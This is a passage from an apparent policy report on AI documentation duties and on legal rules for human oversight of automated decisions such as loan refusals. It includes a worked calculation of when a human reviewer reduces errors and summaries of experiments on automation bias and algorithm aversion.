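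Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage companies from discussing their data. Developers also cite security and privacy as reasons, according to *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026). But IBM, which faces the same courts and competitors, met every criterion on data, so companies evidently have some choice about what they disclose.

### What gives records force

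Regulators can demand much more information than the public gets. Once the high-risk rules apply, the authorities that enforce them will be entitled to a provider's documentation and, where their work requires it, its training, validation and test data. They will have to give reasons for requesting source code, and must first have found tests and audits insufficient. Access to the data matters more than access to any description of them, because an inspector with the lender's labels and a set of bank statements could find the false defaults even if the datasheet describes the labels as accurate.

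Courts can give companies a reason to keep records by holding missing ones against them. The EU's new product liability rules do this when a manufacturer withholds evidence, but they don't cover a refused loan. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to discrimination in the 1989 *Danfoss* case, which concerned a pay system so opaque that employees could not tell how their employer set their wages. It held that if women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A court might apply the same reasoning to a credit model that nobody can explain, but the applicant would first need figures showing that the model treats one group worse, and usually only the lender has them.

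US federal courts are more cautious about missing electronic records. They may presume that lost files were unfavourable to a party only if it should have preserved them for a lawsuit and meant to deprive its opponent of them, so a company that never wrote anything down runs no such risk. Judges can at least question what a company produces. Meta, the defendant in a copyright case, listed just nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and the judge called the idea that it had used only nine "rather fanciful" (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*).

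The most drastic sanction is an order to delete models, which has been used by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had trained on users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar order in 2023, after its face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

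Deleting only the data would have let these companies keep most of the benefit of taking it, since a trained model no longer needs the photos. Losing the model is a much stronger deterrent. But these three orders were settlements, so no court ruled on how far the FTC's power extends. The remedy also becomes harder to justify as models grow. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM estimated the total cost of one fairly small language model at $10 million. A regulator may hesitate to destroy a far more expensive one because a small share of its data was unlawful.

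A deletion order also depends on records of which data went into which model. If a company has no such records and the regulator has the burden of proof, the company is protected because the regulator can't identify the affected models. If the burden is on the company instead, all its models are at risk because it can't prove that any of them are clean.

### Paperwork and evidence

A common objection is that documentation becomes an end in itself. A company can fill in every section of a form and still have bad data, and staff who spend a month on the form have a month less to correct labels. The low scores in the transparency studies don't refute this objection, because a company could raise its score without improving its data.

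Defenders reply that later checks depend on records. Buscemi and colleagues treat documentation and testing as complementary, since records make a company's choices traceable and tests show how its system performs. Some language model exam scores can't be judged without records. If the exam questions were also in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability, so outsiders need to know how much the two overlap. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed this overlap, and none of the 41 entries that Islam and Zaman examined met the same criterion.

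Other tests, such as Gillis's test on hypothetical borrowers, can be run without knowledge of the training data. Records become necessary only after a model fails. In lending, documentation is therefore more useful for repairing a model than for detecting its faults.

Liability gives companies reasons both to keep records and to keep them vague. Suppose an engineer at the lender notices odd default rates at the branch and wants to note this in the datasheet. The note would help a colleague correct the labels, but it would also help a rejected applicant prove that the lender knew about the problem. A cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out, especially if the datasheet is public. Keeping the datasheet confidential but letting regulators inspect it reduces this risk, though a court may still order the lender to produce it. The lender would have a better reason to keep the note if courts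 and regulators treated a missing record more harshly than one that discloses a problem.

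## How laws require human oversight, and when oversight reduces errors

Laws give people different roles in automated decisions. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, so a company can avoid the restriction by involving a person. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to make human oversight effective. Other rules let people who have received a decision against them ask a human to review it. A lender in the EU may be subject to all of these, and they give it different incentives when it decides whether to use a loan officer, how much to train one and how much time to allow for each decision.

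### Restrictions on decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions. A decision may be fully automated if this is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

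In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, citing the ban in Article 22 and the duty to tell people how a company uses their data (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, it was the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

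Uber's case was easy because no human reviewed the deactivations at all. A more careful company would have someone sign them. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications a year. An officer who confirms 200 recommendations an hour needs 50 hours for all of them, while officers who spend twenty minutes on each file need more than 3,300 hours. If both count as human involvement, Article 22 gives the lender an incentive to choose the faster review. The lender would no longer need consent or another exception, and the applicant would lose the right to demand a proper review.

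In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities warn companies against fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who signs every decision without reading it is in the loop under Baum and Laux's causal test, but under the guidelines those decisions are still solely automated.

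The Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

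The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise applicants couldn't get an explanation of their score, because only the bank would owe them one, and it wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Having a loan officer at the bank therefore doesn't exempt the agency from the rules on automated decisions if the officer nearly always follows its score. In the German proceedings, a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

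The ruling doesn't define "strongly". An agency could require banks by contract to consider other facts too, and the banks could still refuse everyone with a low score. A court would then have to find out how the officers make decisions in practice.

Similar questions may arise in hiring. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a typical process in which software reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist, and the personnel department makes the final choice. But a recruiter may never consider an applicant whom the software ranked 300th, and in that case the score is effectively the decision. Treating it as such in law would extend *SCHUFA*, which was about credit, only slightly.

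### What counts as meaningful involvement

Newer laws define solely automated decisions in their text. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The government can also issue regulations specifying whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

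California's privacy agency has written a more practical test. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. To fall outside the rules, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An officer who sees only a score and a button would fail. (Many lenders will escape the rules for another reason, because California's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal law on financial privacy.)

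These tests concern the reviewer's position and working method. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) instead defines oversight by its results in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The EDPS warns that just adding a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful decisions. The document expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a company can't be fined for falling short of its definitions. These definitions are harder to meet than the legal tests, since a competent, well-informed officer with full authority can still make decisions worse.

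### Proposals to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article, which now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, would instead list the conditions under which companies may make them. Those conditions would stay much the same, except that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the current wording, a bank's customer can argue that an automated loan decision wasn't necessary because the bank employs people who can assess loans.

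EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, feared that automated decisions would become the default in employment and credit, and that human intervention would become a formality. It was more positive in its later *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), because a compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change to the article's structure.

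The June draft by the presidency of the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to automated decisions and keeps the right to human intervention. But its recitals still say that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. They also say that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one.

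The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), although the German objections Rudl reports concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. None of this is law yet. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Parliament then has to negotiate with the Council, and any line of the text could still change.

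Since February 2026, UK companies have been free to make most significant decisions about people by software alone, as long as they tell those people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

If the ban is loosened so that a lender may refuse people automatically, the lender has less reason to pay an officer to sign refusals unread, which critics of the change might welcome. The officer then handles complaints instead of decisions, and the protection depends on how many people complain and what happens when they do.

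### The duty to make oversight effective

By contrast, a company can't escape the AI Act's main oversight duties by adding a person. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

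Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 14 mentions automation bias, but requires only that the provider enable overseers to stay aware of it. Under Article 26, the deployer must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it finds a serious risk.

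For a lender, these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. They give the lender a reason to buy training and the provider a reason to build warnings and stop buttons, because an inspector can ask to see them. Neither article sets a minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A lender could document excellent training and still give its officers only 18 seconds per file. A regulator would need data on the officers' performance to argue convincingly that such oversight is ineffective.

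The split between provider and deployer also causes problems. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examine recruitment software built on another company's language model. The software's provider is responsible for complying with the Act, but may not get enough technical information from the model's developer to show that it does. Punzi and colleagues warn that the employer using the software, which is one step further from the developer, may therefore struggle to maintain meaningful oversight. For example, if a recruiter asks why a candidate scored 62, the software's provider may be unable to explain the score.

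The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police are among the main users of such systems, so the waiver could exempt much of the technology's use.

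### Review on demand

The right to human intervention under Article 22 applies only after a decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions, but no right to have a human decide again. In California, a business can generally refuse to let people opt out of automated decisions if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

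In its original 2024 form, Colorado's AI Act entitled a person who received an adverse decision to the reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before these duties applied. Its approach suits the borrower whose branch recorded repayments as defaults, because the borrower has bank statements that the model's developers never saw.

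Companies save money if few people use these rights. A lender might mention the right to appeal only on page nine of a letter, or ask for documents that take a month to obtain. It also has little reason to give the reviewer much independence, since every reversal suggests that the model was wrong. However, a reviewer who receives only forty appeals a week has time to read them.

### Oversight as error detection

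None of these laws guarantees that human review reduces errors. Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations to grant or refuse loans, and 5% of them are wrong. An officer checks them all and reverses 30% of the wrong ones, but also 5% of the right ones. As there are only two possible answers, reversing a wrong recommendation makes it right, and reversing a right one makes it wrong:

| | Recommendations | Reversed | Wrong after review |
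|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Right at first | 9,500 | 475 | 475 |
| Total | 10,000 | 625 | 825 |

The officer has increased the number of errors from 500 to 825. The officer shows some skill, being six times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. But there are nineteen times as many right recommendations, so the officer reverses more right ones than wrong ones.

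The general condition needs three quantities:

- *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- *h* is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer reverses.
- *f* is the share of right recommendations that the overseer reverses.

Before review, the share of errors is *p*. Review removes *h* × *p* of them and adds *f* × (1 − *p*) new ones, so

errors after review = *p* − *h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

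This is smaller than *p* only if

*h* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*)

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives the highest rate of mistaken reversals that the officer can afford:

*f* < *h* × *p* / (1 − *p*) = 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 1.6%

For oversight to reduce errors, the officer must therefore wrongly reverse fewer than 150 of the 9,500 correct recommendations, compared with 475 in the example. This means that more than half of all reversals must be correct. In the example, only 150 of the 625 reversals are correct, or 24%.

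A lender can measure this share only among loans the officer granted against the model's recommendation, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

Reversals are much easier to count, but their number is a poor measure of whether oversight reduces errors. A perfect officer would reverse 5% of the recommendations, and the officer in the example reverses 6.25%, so an inspector who compared the two rates might conclude that the lender's oversight was working well. Yet an officer who accepted every recommendation would leave 500 errors, compared with 825 for the officer in the example. A regulator that demanded a minimum number of reversals as proof of meaningful involvement could therefore easily increase the number of wrong decisions.

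The officer in the example could meet California's requirements of knowledge, analysis and authority, but the officer's oversight is not meaningful under the EDPS's definition because it doesn't improve the decisions.

### Why rare errors are hard to correct

The condition becomes harder to meet as the model gets better. If the officer still reverses 30% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, the results for 10,000 recommendations are:

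| Share wrong at first | Errors before review | Errors after review | *f* must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,150 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 500 | 825 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 565 | 0.3% |

This officer improves decisions only if the model is wrong more than about 14% of the time. If the model erred in 1% of 10,000 cases, even an officer who caught every error would make the decisions worse overall, by correcting 100 recommendations but wrongly changing 495 that were right.

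The calculation strengthens the case for data governance in one respect. When the lender corrects its labels and the model's error rate falls, fewer people suffer wrong decisions, and no correct decisions have to be reversed. The same officer may then introduce more errors than they correct. The earlier examples of officers who catch 20 or 80 of 100 errors left out mistaken reversals, so they overstated the benefit of oversight.

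But the rates used here are invented, and only experiments can show what real overseers achieve. A person's *h* and *f* can also change. If officers become less vigilant as a system improves, as Bauer expects, *f* will fall, but *h* may fall to almost nothing.

Officers can also be more selective about their reasons for reversing a recommendation. Suppose the lender allows a reversal only if the officer finds a document that the model didn't have, such as a hospital letter. The officer now catches 10% of the errors, a third as many as before, but wrongly reverses only 0.2% of the right recommendations. This makes the officer far more useful than before, because the reversals remove 50 errors and add only 19, leaving 469.

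The number of errors also depends on which files the officer reads. If the lender picks out 1,000 doubtful files, such as those of farmers, and the model is wrong about 300 of them, the original officer will correct 90 of those errors and introduce 35 new ones. The total falls from 500 errors to 445, and the officer reads only a tenth of the files.

Review on demand also directs the reviewer to files that are more likely to contain errors, if people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. Suppose the model refuses 2,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. If 20% of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the others appeal, the reviewer receives 130 appeals, of which 40 (31%) are justified. At the same rates as before, the reviewer corrects 12 wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses four or five right ones.

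This is an improvement, but it still leaves 188 people wrongly refused, most of whom never appealed. The reviewer could do better than these rates, because people who appeal can bring new evidence. But even if every justified appeal succeeded, 160 people would still be wrongly left without a loan. Appeals also don't correct loans that were wrongly approved, because the people who receive them don't appeal.

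### When errors differ in cost

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Let *C* be the cost of leaving a wrong recommendation in place, and *K* the cost of reversing a right one. Review then pays off if

*h* × *p* × *C* > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *K*

In the original example, the officer corrects 150 errors and creates 475. The review is worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than about 3.2 times (475 / 150) as much harm as a mistaken reversal.

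Whether the officer's review is worthwhile depends on whose losses count. Suppose an officer reviews only refusals, 5% of which are wrong. A wrong refusal loses the lender perhaps €500 in profit, while a loan to someone who defaults might lose it €5,000. The lender should then accept the officer's work only if *f* is below about 0.16%, a tenth of the earlier limit. For the applicant, a wrong refusal might mean losing a house. A lender that follows its own interest will therefore tell officers to reverse fewer refusals than applicants would like, which is a reason for the law to intervene. The law shouldn't push for as many reversals as possible, though, because a borrower who can't repay is also worse off with the loan.

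Some errors are also far worse than others of the same type. Suppose 10 of the 500 errors are disasters that each do 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error or a mistaken reversal. The damage before review is 490 + 10 × 100 = 1,490. If the officer catches 30% of both ordinary errors and disasters, the damage after review, including 475 from mistaken reversals, is 343 + 700 + 475 = 1,518, slightly more than before. But if disasters look odd enough for the officer to catch eight of the ten, it falls to 343 + 200 + 475 = 1,018.

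The officer makes more errors than the model in both versions, 825 in one and 820 in the other, but notices the disastrous errors in only one of them. The best argument for human oversight of an accurate system is that people may catch its disastrous errors, even if they make more errors overall. This argument requires evidence that people are better at spotting severe errors than ordinary ones. The refusal of an applicant with no debts and a large income may stand out, but a disastrous loan based on a well-forged payslip may look like any other.

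The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification makes sense only on this view of costs. Suppose a system reports 10,000 matches, 500 of them wrong, and each checker rejects 30% of wrong matches and 5% of right ones. Because both people must confirm a match, either can reject it. If they judge independently, a wrong match survives both checks with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and a right one with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%:

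| | No check | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches confirmed | 500 | 350 | 245 |
| Right matches rejected | 0 | 475 | 926 |
| Total errors | 500 | 825 | 1,171 |

The second checker spares 105 people a wrong identification but rejects another 451 correct matches. Adding that checker is worthwhile if stopping an innocent person is more than about 4.3 times as bad as missing the right one, and many people would say it is. If half of the matches were wrong before checking, as may happen when a camera scans a large crowd for a few suspects, each checker would also reduce the total number of errors.

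All of this assumes that the two people judge independently. If the second sees that the first has confirmed a match and always agrees, 350 innocent people are still wrongly identified, even though the police have paid for a second check.

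## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors and bias

The calculation of how oversight affects errors used an invented loan officer. Experiments can measure what real people do, because researchers know which advice is wrong and can decide who sees it. The experiment closest to the lender's situation tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating.

### Lenders and recruiters with a fair or a discriminatory AI

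Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, report an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In the first stage, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which measured how well they worked. They also received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

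The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and lending professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the generic AI and a third had the fair one. The AI graded both applicants and showed how much each characteristic had counted toward the grade. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had worked or repaid a loan.

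The warning didn't make participants more careful. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI recommended one applicant as strongly as it could, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The AI still influenced who was chosen. Without it, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, participants chose Italians less often than without any AI. The conference paper also reports that, with the generic AI, the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, is less clear about this. Its detailed analysis describes the generic AI as reducing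 the bias against men overall, and finds that the bias reversed into one against women among male participants.

Before the experiment, participants said which applicants they favoured, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The more strongly participants preferred a group, the more often they chose its members, with or without an AI, and neither AI consistently weakened or strengthened this link. This eases the worry that prejudiced people might use a fair AI's grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. But it also means that the fair AI didn't stop people from acting on their prejudices.

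The professionals also chose applicants badly:

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid by the lenders' choices | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Repaid by the AI's choices | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved by the recruiters' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the AI's choices | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Participants without an AI did no better than random selection. Those with an AI did no better than those without, though they would have earned more by always following it. The AI's advantage may be smaller than the table shows, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants and kept no separate test set.

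Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. This is the opposite of automation bias, but it didn't protect Italian applicants. People who ignore an AI's advice at random reduce the effect of its discrimination without detecting it. The results would probably have been even more biased if the generic AI had made every choice alone. The study therefore shows that oversight left some of the harm in place, even though participants knew about the risk, but not that a discriminatory system is just as harmful with human oversight as without it.

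For gender, changing the model's inputs did what oversight had failed to do, which supports putting data governance first. But the change was crude. The researchers tried more sophisticated methods of removing bias but couldn't protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they deleted both. Gillis's simulations showed that deleting such attributes may not work with real loan applications.

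Asking overseers about their work would not have revealed any of this. Participants who used the fair AI rated it no fairer than other participants rated the generic one, and people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A regulator that asked a lender's officers how they use the lender's model could get sincere answers unrelated to what they do.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice

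Overseers can fail in several ways. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an omission error). Algorithm aversion leads them to reject good advice. In selective adherence, they follow advice when it fits a stereotype and ignore it otherwise. A remedy for one failure can make another worse, since overseers who learn to distrust the model will accept fewer wrong recommendations but also reject more right ones.

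In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured commission errors among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

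The AI helped on average. When the experts had no time limit, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points without the AI and 11.7 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, an expert switched from their original side of this threshold to the AI's. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

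The two results are compatible. Suppose the true figure is 40%, and the AI leads an expert to lower an estimate of 60% to 45%. That removes 15 points of error but leaves the estimate on the same side of the cutoff. If the true figure is 28% and the expert goes from 27% to 23%, the error grows by only four points, but the patient's sample now appears unfit for the test. Whether the AI improved the experts' work depends on whether the size of the error or the side of the cutoff matters more to patients.

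Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 out of 560). The 560 include all the images on which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement on those images, so the rate among the rest must be higher. However, an expert whose estimates are close to 25% may cross that threshold on a second look even without advice, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often this happens.

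*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a test in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did better than 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own country's or an adversary's. In most trials, they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

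In the easier trials with an AI, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, close to what guessing would produce. The researchers adjusted for this too, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people gained experience with AI in between.

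According to the paper, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice didn't help them accept good advice. This figure is probably too high. The paper counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer, but its totals are about as large as the number of all easier trials with an AI. This suggests that the totals include trials in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer, and that people who kept that answer were counted as rejecting the advice.

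Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more often when it matches a stereotype about a group. In one, 904 participants showed this tendency whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that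 the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

Neither group was more willing to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Apparent misplaced trust in algorithms may therefore sometimes be a general tendency to take advice, in which case replacing the model with an experienced colleague would not help.

Gaudeul and colleagues also believe that people followed advice selectively. They report that participants overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. A simpler explanation also fits their data. Someone who prefers men will choose men with or without an AI, and will seem to be following it whenever it recommends a man. Preferences had about as much influence without an AI as with one, so the AI may not have increased the effect of anyone's prejudice on their choices.

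The experiments provide much less evidence about omission errors. The pathologists saw an AI estimate for every image, and the Joint Research Centre's AI graded every applicant. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer. This gap matters for a lender whose officers review only the files that the model marks as doubtful, because the worst mistakes may be in the other files.

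### When people and AI do better together

The largest comparison of such experiments is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The three researchers collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. To compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and writing text, they used a standard measure called Hedges' *g*:

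*g* = (average with both − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much scores typically vary. If it is 10 points on a test, a *g* of −0.23 means that people with an AI scored 2.3 points lower than whatever they are compared with. The main results were:

| Experiments | Compared with | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of people and AI | −0.23 |
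| People better than AI | The better of people and AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | The better of people and AI | −0.54 |
| Choosing between options | The better of people and AI | −0.27 |
| Creating something | The better of people and AI | +0.19 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them would have done alone. The gain in creative tasks is based on few results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and tasks that involve choosing is statistically significant.

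The relevant comparison for oversight laws is between a person working with an AI and the AI alone, because a company would use the AI alone if the law didn't require a person. When the AI was better than people, adding a person made the results worse by about half a standard deviation. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone. A lender usually buys a model because it expects the model to predict defaults better than its officers do, so the first case is more likely in lending. That case has probably become more common in other fields too, since AI systems have improved a lot since 2023.

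Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both cases with one experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 cases wrong in both tasks. People using it made only 10 errors with the bird pictures, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27. They made 31 with the hotel reviews, so they overturned more of its right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People can see what a bird looks like, but a well-written fake review contains few signs that it is fake.

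Like the hotel review readers, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had no good reason to overrule the AI, because they couldn't predict from a short profile who would repay. Results also varied widely across the 106 experiments, and the researchers couldn't explain most of the differences, so a lender can't infer from the average what its own officers would achieve.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice. Only ten of the papers included any participants who were told the right answer after each case.

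Results tended to be better when people got this feedback, most clearly when the AI also explained its advice. The *g* was about +0.30 for explanations with feedback, compared with −0.31 for explanations alone. Perhaps explanations make advice more convincing whether or not it is right, and only feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. But the positive figure comes from just 24 results and is too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the experiments gave feedback to only some participants, so something else about these studies may explain the difference.

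Feedback is also harder to give in lending than in a laboratory, because repayment takes years and refused applicants leave no repayment record. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is late or unreliable.

Doctors and AI systems can make more accurate diagnoses if neither supervises the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made from over 2,100 realistic patient descriptions. Groups of several people and several models were more accurate than people or models alone, because people and models make different kinds of mistakes.

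Suppose two doctors and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If the doctors copy the model's answer, the vote will be right only 80% of the time, no matter how many doctors take part. In practice the gain from answering independently would be smaller, because the doctors and the model tend to get the same difficult cases wrong.

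This is good evidence that people can improve on an accurate AI, but not evidence for oversight as most laws describe it. An overseer normally sees the system's answer and makes the final decision, while a member of such a group contributes one judgement among several. A lender could imitate the group by having two officers assess a file before either sees the model's recommendation, but it would have to pay for two full assessments of each application.

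### Why people let errors through

A small amount of extra work can make people less likely to reject an AI's errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the US check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggested figures, so they knew which were wrong. Participants who had to correct the figures they marked as wrong were more likely to accept wrong figures than those who only had to mark them.

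A lender creates the same incentive if officers can accept a recommendation with one click but must write three paragraphs to override it. The written reasons may help an auditor and prevent some careless reversals, but having to write them also makes it tempting to agree with the model.
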